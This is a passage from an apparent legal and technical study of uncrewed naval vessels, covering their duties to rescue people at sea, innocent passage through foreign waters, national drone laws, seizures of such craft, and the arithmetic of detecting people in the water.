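While these writers debated whether uncrewed ships had a lesser duty to help, IMO was drafting the MASS Code for merchant ships. The goal of Chapter 21 is to ensure "that the duties and tasks regarding search and rescue are fulfilled". The chapter does not bind warships, but it is the most detailed official statement of what rescue by an uncrewed ship should involve.

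Under the chapter, the master should comply with the relevant SOLAS requirements and other applicable international law. The ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan that enables the master to help people in distress. Anyone should be able to use the rescue equipment on board safely without a crew. The ship should be able to accommodate people safely until it delivers them to a place of safety. They should have information, a way to talk to the remote centre and access to whatever the ship provides for their safety.

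The draft that Halog discusses had nearly the same content as the adopted text but a different structure. The Code sorts its provisions into goals, functional requirements that a ship meets to achieve each goal, and expected performance, which describes in more detail how the ship should meet those requirements. The draft listed crew-independent equipment and accommodation as expected performance under the requirement for a plan, but the adopted text makes each a separate functional requirement. Only the provisions on communication and access to safety arrangements remain under expected performance.

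The IMO gave the two most expensive provisions more weight at the end of the process. Halog had already concluded from the draft that only relaying a distress signal would not satisfy the duty, and that having no crew did not lower the standard. The final structure supports that conclusion more strongly than the draft.

Read literally, the provisions on equipment and accommodation still do not require a ship to carry a recovery net or retrieve anyone. The first covers rescue equipment "provided on board", and the second covers people "retrieved on board". This narrower reading is harder to defend because a footnote refers to SOLAS regulation III/17-1, which requires ships to have plans and procedures for recovering people from the water. A ship could do little with these plans if it had no means of carrying them out.

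Flag States also have some discretion when they certify a ship. The model certificate lists search and rescue among the chapters that apply where the authorities consider compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". The accompanying record has space for authorised departures from existing rules and the alternatives the ship offers. An authority could therefore accept something other than a cabin and a boarding ladder, but it would have to record what it accepted. Navies could do the same without applying the Code, by explaining in writing what each class of vessel can do for survivors. This would make it easier to judge whether the State had prepared properly.

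### Rescue after a battle

In war, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 adds a duty to search. After each engagement, the parties to the conflict must, without delay, "take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked ...". They must also protect the survivors from ill-treatment, ensure adequate care and search for the dead. The duty covers enemy sailors as well as a navy's own.

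Article 18 does not require a ship to stop for survivors while other enemy forces can still attack it. The duty is also limited to what is "possible". According to a 2017 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties must judge this in good faith, using the information reasonably available to them at the time. The duty rests on each party to the conflict as a whole, so one ship may meet it by calling another. But the ICRC adds that a ship close to the survivors may be the only one able to save them.

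Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) argue in *Naval robots and rescue* that uncrewed vessels could leave the Article 18 duty to take "all possible measures" with no practical effect. If the only vessel near enough has no means of helping, there may be no possible measures to take. A navy could then leave people to drown whom a crewed ship would have picked up, and still comply with Article 18. Sparrow and colleagues propose designing some capacity for rescue into naval robots from the start.

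The moral case for rescue at sea begins with mutual protection, since anyone who goes to sea may need rescue but few ships have to provide it. The practice therefore places little burden on each navy and greatly benefits every sailor. It also gives people in the water hope and helps families learn what happened to their relatives. Finally, a shipwrecked enemy has stopped fighting and needs help like anyone else. Sparrow and colleagues add that engineers have less personal reason than sailors to protect this practice, because they don't expect to end up in the water themselves.

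The main objection compares uncrewed vessels with weapons. Mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles cannot rescue anyone, and the law does not require their designers to make them capable of it. On this view, Article 18 binds the people who fight, and they may choose tools that are useless for rescue as long as they carry out the duty in some other way. Rescue equipment would also make vessels heavier, slower and more expensive, and stopping to use it could reveal a vessel's position.

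The comparison works well for a boat that a navy fills with explosives and steers into a target, since nothing remains to help the survivors, but poorly for a vessel that fires a missile and stays in the area. Sparrow and colleagues make this distinction and point out that older weapons could not have carried out a rescue, so the question of requiring one did not arise. They limit their claim to vessels above a certain size that remain at sea for long periods. The case for requiring rescue is weaker where a nearby crewed ship controls the vessel and can collect survivors itself.

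Navies also cannot easily treat a large uncrewed vessel as merely a weapon, because if they want it to have a ship's immunity and navigational rights, they can hardly deny that it has a ship's duties. Sparrow and colleagues argue that any craft that counts as a vessel has the same rescue obligations as other vessels. They also argue that owners have less reason to keep an uncrewed vessel out of danger, because it is more expendable than a crewed one. They accept an exception when military commanders need a particular vessel to protect other people.

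Submarines are an older comparison, because they had small crews, little spare room and a strong need to stay hidden. At the Nuremberg trials, lawyers for Admiral Karl Dönitz cited these features to defend his 1942 order not to rescue survivors. The tribunal did not base his sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because the British and Americans had followed similar practices. This only weakly supports exempting uncrewed vessels, since the judges still called his conduct a breach of that law.

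Sparrow and colleagues describe three levels of rescue capacity. At the most basic level, a vessel would detect likely survivors and report their position to friendly, neutral or even enemy forces. It could also release life rafts and other flotation equipment. The most ambitious option is to take people aboard. Sparrow and colleagues thought this was feasible only for very large vessels and probably beyond 2017 technology. They worried that survivors might seize or sabotage the vessel, and thought medical care would be almost impossible unless survivors treated one another.

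The Corsair rescue off Oman has made part of that forecast out of date. Security and medical care remain problems, particularly for wounded enemy sailors whom a navy would hold as prisoners of war. Article 18 requires giving survivors adequate care as well as collecting them.

### Thirty people and no cabin

The table grades four possible responses by an uncrewed naval vessel of Seahawk's size that comes upon a capsized boat in peacetime, with thirty people clinging to it or swimming nearby. The vessel has cameras and a radio but no rescue boat or accommodation, and the nearest crewed ship is three hours away. The last column assumes instead that the boat capsized during a naval battle that has since ended. The table omits SOLAS and the Salvage Convention because their rescue duties do not bind warships.

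| Response | UNCLOS Article 98 and custom | MASS Code chapter 21, as a comparison | Second Geneva Convention, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay the alert | A minimum; insufficient if the vessel can safely do more | Insufficient alone | A minimum; sufficient only if nothing else is possible |
| Stand by | Due unless it seriously endangers the ship | Useful, but only part of an adequate plan | Due where the military situation allows |
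| Drop rafts | Due if the vessel carries them; otherwise the State must justify their absence | Meets the provision on equipment, but not on accommodation | Due if available; a duty to carry them is arguable |
| Take people aboard | Due for as many as the vessel can safely recover | The fullest response, but inadequate without safe accommodation | Due where possible, along with protection and care |

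Relaying the alert takes almost no effort and may bring the help that matters most. But if the vessel then leaves, the survivors will drift. A one-knot current would carry them three nautical miles before the other ship arrived. If nobody knew the current's direction, the survivors could be anywhere within about 28 square nautical miles. By staying, the vessel could keep reporting their position and guide the rescuers to them. No text gives the master a good reason to leave unless staying would seriously endanger the vessel or, in war, be militarily impossible.

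Rafts would improve the survivors' chances without requiring anyone on board the vessel. Two sixteen-person rafts would hold all thirty. International equipment standards generally limit a raft that people must move by hand to 185 kilograms, including its container and equipment, so two would weigh at most 370 kilograms. That is about a quarter of one per cent of Seahawk's loaded weight. Even Corsair could carry that weight, though the rafts would use up most of its payload and might not fit. It is hard to see how a State could cite weight to justify leaving rafts off a vessel of Seahawk's size that operates far from other ships.

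Taking everyone aboard is harder. The same standards assume 82.5 kilograms per person for life rafts, so thirty people would weigh about 2.5 tonnes, more than Corsair could carry. Seahawk could probably bear the weight, which is less than 2% of its own, but people moving about on deck could affect its stability. Exhausted people would need a low place to climb aboard, and the propellers and rolling hull could injure them while they boarded. If the vessel had no ladder or net, a master could reasonably keep it at a safe distance.

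If survivors were about to drown, lacking a cabin would not justify a vessel's refusal to take them aboard. An open deck does not meet the MASS Code's provision on accommodation, but it may be better than the water until the other ship arrives. If people are already in rafts, leaving them there might be safer than bringing them alongside. The correct response depends on the temperature, the waves, the survivors' strength and how soon other help can arrive.

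A remote master with a working link could weigh those facts and speak to the rescue centre. Without a supervisor, the software would have to make that judgement. It could follow simple instructions to send an alert, release the rafts and stay nearby. It would have more difficulty deciding whether a child who had fallen from a raft justified a risky approach, or whether to leave when a second distress call came in. Under Article 98 these are decisions for the master, and a State that sends the vessel out without contact must show how it has provided for them.

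## Legal texts on navigation in another State's coastal waters

People in distress are often close to a coast, and the nearest vessel may be foreign. Foreign ships may pass through those waters under the right of innocent passage, which Articles 17 to 32 of UNCLOS define. The United Nations' *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone* reproduces these articles in full. Article 17 gives the right to "ships of all States". This includes warships, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's briefing *What does Russia's new maritime law mean for Baltic security*. The right does not extend to internal waters, such as ports and lagoons, which foreign ships need permission to enter.

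### Innocent passage as a list of tasks

For a vessel with no supervisor, designers have to turn the articles on passage into tasks for software.

| Task | Article | What the vessel must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 18 | Cross without loitering, and stop only for a permitted reason |
| Avoid certain activities | 19 | Hold back any equipment whose use would make the passage non-innocent |
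| Follow sea lanes and traffic schemes | 22 | Carry current charts and keep to the correct lane |
| Notice a temporary closure | 25(3) | Receive the published notice, work out the area and dates, and plan another route |
| Obey the collision rules | 21(4) | Keep a lookout, give way and signal like any other ship |
| Obey other local laws on passage | 21(4) | Know the limits on anchoring, reporting and pollution that apply at its position |

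The first task conflicts with a common safety feature, because passage must be "continuous and expeditious" and many fallback states consist of stopping. Article 18(2) allows a ship to stop if this is incidental to ordinary navigation, or if force majeure or distress makes it necessary. Deliberate jamming by a third party might count as force majeure. An ordinary loss of signal is a weaker case, because the designers expected it and planned for it. A navy could argue that stopping after a lost link is part of ordinary navigation for this kind of ship, and that argument will get stronger if merchant ships start to do the same under the MASS Code.

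A more cautious design would have the vessel leave the territorial sea by a route that someone had checked beforehand. From six nautical miles inside the outer limit, this would take half an hour at 12 knots. This option best satisfies Article 18, but it also demands more of the collision-avoidance software, because the vessel would be moving through coastal traffic with nobody able to correct it.

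Article 19(2) lists twelve kinds of activity that make passage prejudicial to the coastal State. A machine can easily avoid some of them, such as fishing or firing weapons. Collecting information is harder to avoid, because the cameras and radar the vessel needs to keep a lookout may also record a naval base. The article covers only acts "aimed at" collecting information that would harm the State's defence or security, so lookout cameras are acceptable, but a detour for a better view of the base is not. Research and surveying are also listed, whether or not their aim is harmful, so a vessel that routinely maps the seabed would have to stop mapping at the 12-mile line.

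A frigate's captain can order the sonar off and later testify that they did. An unsupervised vessel needs a setting that turns the sonar off automatically, preferably with a record of which sensors were running. This record could be better evidence than an officer's memory, but the flag State would hold it and might not want to share it.

Launching or taking on board an aircraft or a "military device" also makes a ship's passage non-innocent. A warship therefore can't launch an armed or scouting boat like Corsair while passing through a foreign territorial sea. It has to launch the boat earlier, and the boat then needs its own right of passage, which favours treating it as a ship. If the boat is only equipment, its protection depends on the ship that launched it, and Klein, Guilfoyle and colleagues (2020), in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, question whether that ship's immunity can extend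 to a craft hundreds of miles away.

The last item on the list is any other activity without "a direct bearing on passage". In *Threats to critical maritime infrastructure in the Baltic Sea region*, Jacobsson (2025) names interpreting this clause as one of the challenges for international lawyers. Under a broad reading, it could cover practising manoeuvres to test a vessel's software while crossing. A navy can avoid the dispute by testing elsewhere.

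### Stopping to help

Article 18(2) also permits a ship to stop or anchor to help people, ships or aircraft in danger or distress, and the stop still counts as passage. A vessel that waits beside a capsized boat six miles off a foreign beach keeps its right to be there, so its master can obey the duty to assist without breaking the rules on passage.

The permission mentions only stopping and anchoring, but a rescue might require more. If a swimmer has drifted out of sight, for example, the vessel must turn back and search. A sensible reading would allow a short search near the last known position, because stopping alone would often achieve nothing.

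The purpose of passage must also be to cross the territorial sea or to go to or from a port. A vessel outside the 12-mile limit that enters only to save someone does neither. The US Navy's handbook for commanders covers this case under a separate right of "assistance entry", which allows ships to enter without permission when the location of the danger is reasonably well known, but not to search. A coastal State that rejected this right could treat the entry as an intrusion.

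Some ways of helping could also raise problems under Article 19. Releasing a life raft should be allowed, since a raft is hardly a military device. But the ban on launching aircraft has no exception for rescue, so a vessel that sent up a small drone to look for survivors would depend on the coastal State's tolerance. Article 19 also covers loading or unloading people contrary to immigration law. Taking a drowning person aboard is unlikely to break this rule, but bringing that person ashore requires entering a port, and therefore permission.

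The coastal State cannot see why a foreign naval vessel has stopped. On shore radar, a vessel that spends three hours beside a swimmer could look much the same as one spying on a harbour. The duty to assist includes reporting to the local rescue centre, and this report is also the vessel's best evidence that its passage is still innocent. If the vessel correctly stops to help but tells nobody, the coastal State might send a patrol boat without knowing about the swimmer.

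### What a coastal State may regulate

Article 21(1) allows a coastal State to make laws about innocent passage on eight subjects:

- safety of navigation and maritime traffic
- protection of navigational aids and other installations
- protection of cables and pipelines
- conservation of living resources
- fisheries
- the environment and pollution
- marine research and surveys
- customs, tax, immigration and health

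A record of a defence committee hearing at France's Assemblée nationale describes the list as exhaustive. The coastal State must publish its laws, and foreign ships must comply with them. Under Article 22, the State may also require ships to use particular lanes, which it must mark on charts.

Article 25(3) allows the coastal State to close specified areas temporarily if this is essential to its security, for example during weapons exercises. The closure takes effect only after the State publishes it. A vessel that has not updated its charts during a month at sea could enter an area that closed last week, and the lack of anyone on board to read the notice would not excuse the navy.

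Local rules can be very specific. The Préfecture maritime de la Méditerranée, the French authority for navigation off the country's southern coast, cites a 2023 order that regulates anchoring and stopping by ships 45 metres or longer. Another order sets rules for reporting incidents. Seahawk is just under the 45-metre threshold, but Defiant, at about 55 metres, exceeds it. If the anchoring order applied to foreign naval vessels, a fallback state that stopped Defiant off Marseille could break a local rule that does not apply in the open ocean. The designers would have to give the vessel each coast's rules and a way to keep them up to date.

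### Whether a State may refuse a vessel because it is uncrewed

Article 21(2) bars a coastal State from applying its laws on passage to the "design, construction, manning or equipment" of foreign ships unless those laws give effect to generally accepted international rules or standards. The limit is practical, because a ship cannot change its hull or crew at every border. A law requiring at least one person on board would be a manning rule, so it would have to give effect to such a rule or standard to apply to foreign ships.

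It is hard to find a legal basis for a coastal State to refuse innocent passage to a ship only because nobody is on board. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not expressly require the master and crew to be on board, and the MASS Code provides for a master ashore. Under Article 24 of the Convention, a coastal State may not impose requirements whose practical effect is to deny or impair innocent passage. Article 19 also gives the State little support, because it lists activities that make passage non-innocent, and the absence of people on board is not an activity.

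A State that wanted to refuse passage could argue that the vessel is not a ship and so has no right of passage. It could also rely on the exception in Article 21(2). Pelliard and Riaz (2025), in *Le drone naval, un drone de guerre*, a study for the French Navy, wrote that sailing with no crew was still illegal in international waters. If so, a coastal State that turned such a ship away would only be applying an accepted rule. But they wrote this before IMO adopted the MASS Code, which lets governments accept ships with nobody on board, so the claim is now much harder to defend.

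A coastal State can rely on the exception more easily against a vessel that nobody supervises, because the requirement in Article 94(4) that every ship be in the charge of a master and officers is as widely accepted as any rule in the treaty. The State could say that it refuses the vessel because no one, aboard or elsewhere, is in charge of it. However, Article 94 imposes its duties on the flag State. Under Article 94(6), another State that sees signs of poor control may report the facts to the flag State, which must investigate. That remedy suggests the drafters did not expect coastal States to enforce Article 94 themselves by closing their waters.

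The coastal State would do better to rely on its power over the safety of navigation. It could require every ship in a busy strait or approach to answer a radio call within, say, three minutes. This rule would regulate what ships do, and a crewed ship with nobody listening to the radio would break it too. The flag State would reply that if only a person can answer properly, the rule is in effect a manning requirement. That reply is persuasive only if answering serves no real safety purpose, and in heavy traffic it clearly does. A remotely supervised vessel could easily comply with the same rule.

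The treaty's rules on discrimination leave some room for treating uncrewed vessels differently. Article 24 prohibits discrimination against the ships of any particular State, so it might allow a rule for all uncrewed vessels, even if only a few navies had any. Article 25(3) is stricter about temporary closures because it prohibits discrimination "among foreign ships" generally. A State would therefore have trouble justifying a closure that applied only to uncrewed vessels. Routing them through a particular lane would be easier to justify, since Article 22 requires States to consider the special characteristics of particular ships.

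On balance, a coastal State may not refuse a ship only because nobody is on board. It has a much better case against a vessel that cannot answer calls, follow a closure or obey the collision rules, because its objection is then to the vessel's conduct. An unsupervised vessel is more likely to fail in these ways, but the State would need evidence that the vessel has failed or is known to be unable to comply.

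Governments also have to consider reciprocity. Pelliard and Riaz point out that if France claims a warship's rights for its naval drones, it must accept the same claim for foreign drones near French coasts. France is a naval power and has the world's second-largest exclusive economic zone, the belt up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a State controls fishing and other resources. In 2025 its navy had not yet decided on the drones' status.

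### National laws since 2021

France has gone further than most States in regulating uncrewed craft. It began in May 2020 with a trial scheme for small drones and larger autonomous ships. An official review co-led by the environment inspectorate, the CGEDD, found much drone activity but little interest in autonomous ships among shipowners. A permanent law, Order No 2021-1330, followed in October 2021, and in May 2024 Decree No 2024-461 set out how to apply it.

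France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reviewed the *Draft decree laying down the procedures for implementing Order No 2021-1330* in January 2024. The draft defines a maritime drone as a craft with no people or cargo on board, more than 1 but less than 16 metres long, with a top speed of at most 20 knots. Its gross tonnage must be under 100 and its kinetic energy under 300 kilojoules. Since kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, a drone that can reach 20 knots must weigh less than about 5.7 tonnes. The definition excludes underwater gliders.

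Corsair is too fast to be a maritime drone under this definition. Seahawk is too long, and even at 12 knots it has about 2.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, nine times the limit. A French vessel of that size would instead be an "autonomous vessel". If it could not get an ordinary navigation permit, it would need special authorisation, which the draft makes available for tests, demonstrations and experimental operation.

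For drones that do fit the definition, the draft decree requires human oversight in practice. An operator must either steer the drone or monitor its course, and while monitoring must be able to change the course at any time and communicate with nearby vessels and the authorities. Pelliard and Riaz object that the mandatory operator makes it harder to validate fully autonomous systems. They are right that developers cannot show what a vessel does alone if someone must always be ready to step in, but the requirement also protects everyone else on the water during the trial.

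The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *Order of XXX issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461*, an undated draft, would set more detailed rules. France sent the draft to the European Commission in December 2025 (French government, *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024*, 2025). Owners would have to analyse the risk of losing the link to the drone and plan for it. A drone with a "high" risk rating could normally get a temporary certificate, but not if the rating concerned the collision rules, communications and positioning, or emergency shutdown. A coastal State would want similar abilities from a foreign vessel in its waters.

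These French texts do not ban foreign uncrewed warships from passage. The draft decree mentions foreign navies only in connection with military drones that have not yet entered testing or service, which must carry no ammunition or removable weapons. The draft order exempts French Navy drones and has no explicit exemption for those of other navies, but most of its obligations depend on registration in France, and Article 32 of UNCLOS preserves the immunity of foreign warships. The armed forces ministry (Ministère des Armées) has its own rules on navigation documents for French naval vessels, in which it acknowledges that UNCLOS contains no concept of a drone or an autonomous ship.

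Latvia has concentrated on stopping dangerous craft. *Police to be authorised to land or neutralise drones*, a statement from the Latvian parliament, the Saeima, describes amendments that let police stop remotely operated devices in the air, on land or on water. Police may act only if the device threatens people, protected sites or critical infrastructure, and they have found unlawful use or have reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The amendments do not single out foreign craft. Using this power against a foreign naval vessel would conflict with its immunity. "Remotely operated" is also a poor description of a vessel that is choosing its own course, though a court would probably not exempt the owner on that ground.

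Estonia's recent law covers threats from ships in general. UNITED24 Media's *Estonia Authorizes Navy to Use Force Against Threats in Baltic Waters* reported that the draft amendments required military personnel first to contact the captain of a suspect vessel and request a change of course. That step depends on the vessel having a captain who can hear the request. President Alar Karis signed the amendments in 2025, and RBC-Ukraine's *Estonian soldiers to receive authority to sink enemy ships* says they allow force against threats to targets such as ports and critical infrastructure.

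### A request, an order to leave and responsibility for damage

UNCLOS gives coastal States few remedies against a warship. Under Article 30, if a warship breaks the coastal State's laws on passage and disregards a request to comply, the State may require it to leave the territorial sea immediately. The State may not board the ship, arrest it or fine its officers.

Article 30 mentions only warships, whereas Articles 31 and 32 also cover other government ships on non-commercial service. If a navy stopped claiming that an unsupervised vessel was a warship and classed it as one of these other ships, the coastal State would have no express right to order it to leave. The State could still rely on Article 25, which allows it to take "necessary steps" to prevent passage that is not innocent. But it would have to show that the passage was no longer innocent, and breaking a traffic rule does not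 necessarily prove that.

Under Article 31 of UNCLOS, the flag State bears international responsibility for loss or damage to the coastal State when a warship or other non-commercial government ship fails to comply with local passage laws, UNCLOS or other international law. This suits uncrewed vessels fairly well, because the coastal State does not have to identify a careless officer. If an unsupervised vessel ignored a traffic lane and rammed a patrol boat, the flag State would owe reparation whether the cause was a software error or a bad order. The coastal State would still have to prove the breach and show that it caused the damage, and much of the evidence would be in the vessel's own logs. Article 31 would offer the coastal State little if the vessel ignored the lane without causing loss or damage.

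States often do less than these articles allow. In July 2025 the Russian border guard ship Sochi 500 spent nearly 35 minutes in Estonian waters without permission, according to The Maritime Executive's *Estonia protests after Russian patrol boat violates maritime border* (2025). The Estonian navy identified and watched the ship but did not intervene, and the government protested afterwards. Crewed ships can therefore also enter another State's waters without permission and leave without being forced out.

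### A call from a patrol boat

Suppose that a vessel of Seahawk's size is crossing a foreign territorial sea at 12 knots with no supervisor. It is eight nautical miles from the baseline. Two miles ahead is an area that the coastal State closed yesterday for a firing exercise. A patrol boat calls by radio and asks the vessel to turn south and state its intentions. At 12 knots the vessel covers a fifth of a mile each minute, so it has ten minutes before it enters the closed area. To comply, it has to do the following:

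1. Receive the call, which means listening on the right channel, within range and without jamming.
2. Recognise that the call is for it. The patrol boat may not know its name and may say only "grey vessel on my port bow".
3. Understand the request, by turning accented speech on a noisy channel into a direction, a place and a deadline.
4. Judge whether the caller is genuine. Ordinary marine voice radio has no way of proving who is speaking, so the vessel might compare the call with what its cameras and AIS receiver show.
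5. Check the request against its other duties. A turn to the south might put it in the path of a ferry, and the collision rules still apply.
6. Turn, early and clearly enough for the patrol boat to see that it is complying.
7. Answer with its intentions, and deal with whatever the patrol boat asks next.

A remote operator with a working link could do most of this in a short conversation. Software that does the sixth task well can still fail the whole exchange if it fails at the second or fourth. The last task is also open-ended. A recorded voice could say that the vessel was turning south, but the patrol boat might then ask whether the vessel was armed or had seen a missing fishing boat.

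Designers could reduce the problem. The vessel could answer any call in the territorial sea with a recorded message that gave its nationality, said that nobody was on board and supplied a telephone number for a naval duty officer. The officer could explain the mission but, with no link to the vessel, could not redirect it. A bolder rule would have the vessel leave by the shortest safe route whenever an apparent official challenged it. From its position in the example, this would take about 20 minutes if it could head straight out. The vessel would then obey an order to leave without having to understand it, but anyone who convincingly posed as an official over the radio could drive it away. That risk may be acceptable in peacetime, but a rival could exploit the rule every day in a disputed strait.

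If the vessel does none of these things, the patrol boat will get no reply. Whether the vessel has then "disregarded" the request under Article 30 depends on what the word means. In ordinary use, someone can disregard only what they have noticed, and a flag State might argue that its vessel never registered the request. But, as with the duty to assist, accepting this argument would reward a navy for poor equipment, and it would leave the coastal State worse off than if the vessel had refused. The better view is that a vessel disregards a request if it fails to respond to a clear one made on a channel that ships normally monitor and repeated after a reasonable wait. The coastal State may then order the vessel to leave, though the vessel will not register that order either. The patrol boat's crew can warn other ships and try to reach the flag State through diplomats, but by then the vessel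 may be inside the firing area.

### Seizures of uncrewed craft

Some States have seized foreign uncrewed craft. The best-known case is still China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016. Klein and colleagues describe one glider, a slow underwater craft without a propeller, whereas Pelliard and Riaz write of two. According to Pelliard and Riaz, a Chinese rescue ship made the seizure in waters that both China and the Philippines claimed as part of their exclusive economic zones. They write that China justified it as a response to a violation of zones under its jurisdiction, but they cite no Chinese statement for this. The rules on innocent passage would not have applied even if China's claim to the area were sound, because the seizure took place far outside any territorial sea off the Philippine coast.

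The Iranian cases are closer to the subject because they involved surface vessels. In August and September 2022, Iran captured uncrewed vessels belonging to Task Force 59, the US Navy unit that operates such craft in the Middle East. Iran cited IMO conventions and said the vessels endangered navigation. The United States called them warships and demanded their return. Pelliard and Riaz note that the IMO conventions are for civilian ships, and they doubt that the danger was real. They think Iran mainly wanted to keep Western navies out of the Gulf. They still consider safety of navigation a legitimate argument in principle, given how much oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz.

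China and Iran both returned what they had taken, sometimes with equipment missing and after studying the technology. Neither reason they gave would have justified a seizure under Article 30, which allows a coastal State only to order a warship to leave. The United States therefore had a strong argument if its surface vessels were warships. But Pelliard and Riaz report that some American lawyers doubt whether craft as small as the 7-metre Saildrone Explorer can be ships.

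Pelliard and Riaz conclude that contesting an uncrewed craft's immunity is politically less risky than contesting a crewed ship's. They observe that China has never boarded a foreign warship in the South China Sea, despite some violent encounters there. The contrast with the Sochi 500 also supports their conclusion, but only weakly, because Estonia and Iran are such different States. However, a crew does not guarantee protection. In January 2016 Iran held two US Navy patrol boats and their ten sailors overnight after they strayed into its waters.

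A vessel without a crew is easier to seize, since nobody on board can object, resist or get hurt. Iran's stated reason is also easier to believe, because a small boat that doesn't answer calls does look like a hazard to shipping. A navy can weaken that excuse by giving its vessels proper lights, a truthful AIS signal and someone who answers the radio. If nobody is supervising the vessel, the navy might not learn of a seizure until the vessel fails to arrive.

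## Measured tests of finding people and small craft at sea

A legal duty to help people found at sea protects only those the vessel detects. Crewed warships miss people too, so a fair judgement of an uncrewed vessel needs to compare how often its sensors find a person or small boat with how often a human lookout would do so in the same stated conditions.

### Why a head in the water is hard to see

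A person floating upright shows little more than a head, perhaps 25 centimetres high, and waves hide it much of the time. Suppose the top of the head is 20 centimetres above the average water level, 400 metres from the vessel, and wave crests rise half a metre above that level. A crest anywhere within about 43 metres in front of the head blocks the view from a camera 3 metres up, but it has to be within about 6 metres to block the view of a lookout 20 metres up. Waves that arrive every four seconds are about 25 metres apart, so from a small boat a crest is nearly always in the way, and the head appears only when a wave lifts it.

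Sunlight on the water adds bright flashes about the size of a distant head, and whitecaps do the same in a fresh wind. On radar, echoes from waves are called sea clutter. Operators can suppress it by filtering out weak or short-lived echoes, but a head that keeps disappearing behind waves produces the same kind of echo. A boat, or a life raft with a radar reflector, gives a steadier echo.

Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, prefer thermal cameras for searching from the air, although other warm-blooded animals at the surface show up as bright spots just as people do. Marques and colleagues assume a camera that points straight down, partly because heat readings become less reliable at viewing angles above 45 degrees and partly to keep the horizon and sky out of the picture. A small boat's camera can look down only on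 the water beside the hull. From 3 metres up, its line of sight to a head 200 metres away is less than one degree below the horizontal.

### The search arithmetic

Search planners use a single number, the sweep width, to summarise how well a lookout or sensor finds a given object. It is the area under a curve showing the share of objects detected at each distance to either side of a passing vessel. For example, a vessel that detects half of the swimmers within 0.2 nautical miles on either side and none beyond has a sweep width of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 nautical miles, even though it misses half of the people it passes at close range.

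Coverage, C, compares the water that the vessel effectively sweeps with the area it has to search:

C = (W × speed × time) ÷ area

To turn coverage into a probability, suppose the vessel's track wanders over the area at random and is divided into n short pieces. Each piece effectively sweeps a fraction C/n of the area, so it misses the person with probability 1 − C/n. All n pieces miss with probability (1 − C/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−C), where e is about 2.718. The probability of detection in a random search is therefore 1 − e^(−C).

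For illustration, suppose a vessel searches an area of 10 square nautical miles for two hours at 10 knots, with a sweep width of 0.2 nautical miles. Coverage is 0.4, and the chance of finding the person is about 33%. A better camera that doubled the sweep width would raise the chance only to about 55%, because a random track increasingly crosses water the vessel has already searched. With the original camera, the vessel would need about eleven and a half hours to reach 90%, but Marques and colleagues note that hypothermia can kill in as little as 30 minutes.

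A vessel that steers evenly spaced parallel lines should do somewhat better than the random formula predicts, and software is good at steering such lines. But the person drifts while the vessel searches. A common planning rule multiplies the drift speed by the length of the area, then divides by the vessel's speed times the spacing between its tracks. If the result is below 0.1, planners can ignore drift. In the example, with tracks half a nautical mile apart, a square area and a drift of one knot, the result is about 0.63, so the vessel would have to move its whole pattern with the water. That requires a good estimate of wind and current.

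When the position is well known, a single vessel can use a sector search, which has nine equal legs that repeatedly cross the most likely spot. With legs of one nautical mile at 10 knots, this takes 54 minutes. Coverage of the circle is about 0.57, which corresponds to a 44% chance of finding the person in a random search. The true chance is higher if the person is near the middle.

All these figures apply only if the person is in the area. If that is 80% likely, the 33% in the first example falls to 26%.

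The size of the search area can matter more than the quality of the camera. Marques and colleagues simulated 20 minutes of drift in strong Mediterranean winds and currents, starting from a reported position that might be 800 metres off. The search area grew to 1,200 by 1,200 metres, or about 0.42 square nautical miles. The vessel in the first example could reach a coverage of 1 there in under 13 minutes, which gives a 63% chance of success. A nearby uncrewed vessel with a mediocre camera may therefore be more useful than a frigate that arrives three hours later.

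International search tables for merchant ships put the sweep width for a person in the water at 0.4 nautical miles when visibility is 3 nautical miles, rising to 0.7 when it is 20. Planners halve these values when the wind exceeds 15 knots or the seas exceed a metre, and quarter them above 25 knots or 1.5 metres. The 0.2 in the example corresponds to a merchant ship searching in 3-mile visibility and winds of 15 to 25 knots. Over the same range of visibility, the sweep width is 1.1 to 2.3 nautical miles for a boat under 5 metres long and 2.3 to 5.5 for a four-person life raft. People who climb into a raft dropped by a vessel therefore have a sweep width about six to eight times as large as they had in the water, which is another reason to carry rafts.

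The tables apply to people watching from a merchant ship's bridge, so a navy would have to measure the sweep width of a camera on a low, rolling boat itself. The US Coast Guard once based sweep-width tables on 12,127 sighting reports, which recorded the type of target, its distance, the lookout's height, the wind, the swell and the position of the sun. Sighting reports leave out the targets that lookouts missed, a problem that trials with targets at known positions avoid.

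### What a camera can resolve

Even with a clear view, a camera needs enough pixels on the target. Marques and colleagues use Johnson's criteria, a standard rule that relates the detail in an image to an observer's chance of completing a task. The rule counts detail in cycles, each two pixels wide. An observer has an even chance of detecting that something is there with 0.75 cycles across it, of recognising what kind of thing it is with 3, and of identifying it more exactly with 6. If x is the number of cycles divided by the number that gives an even chance, the usual formula for the probability is

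P = xᵏ ÷ (1 + xᵏ), where k = 2.7 + 0.7x

Marques and colleagues apply the rule to a drone, but it also works for a vessel. By this rule, a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 30-degree view has an even chance of detecting a head 25 centimetres across at about 200 metres, of recognising it at 50 metres and of identifying it at 25. At 100 metres, the chance of detection is about 94%. For a skiff that shows a side 5 metres long and a metre high, the camera has an even chance of detection at about 1,800 metres and of recognition at about 450.

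These distances are theoretical and assume a clean lens, clear air and no waves. A narrower lens would extend them, but the camera would see less of the sea at once. A 50% chance of detection requires only one and a half pixels across the head, which a glint or a gull could easily fill. Marques and colleagues cite research in which a patch of five by five pixels was enough to detect people with thermal cameras if people were the only expected targets and false alarms did not matter much. With the camera above, a head spans five pixels at about 60 metres.

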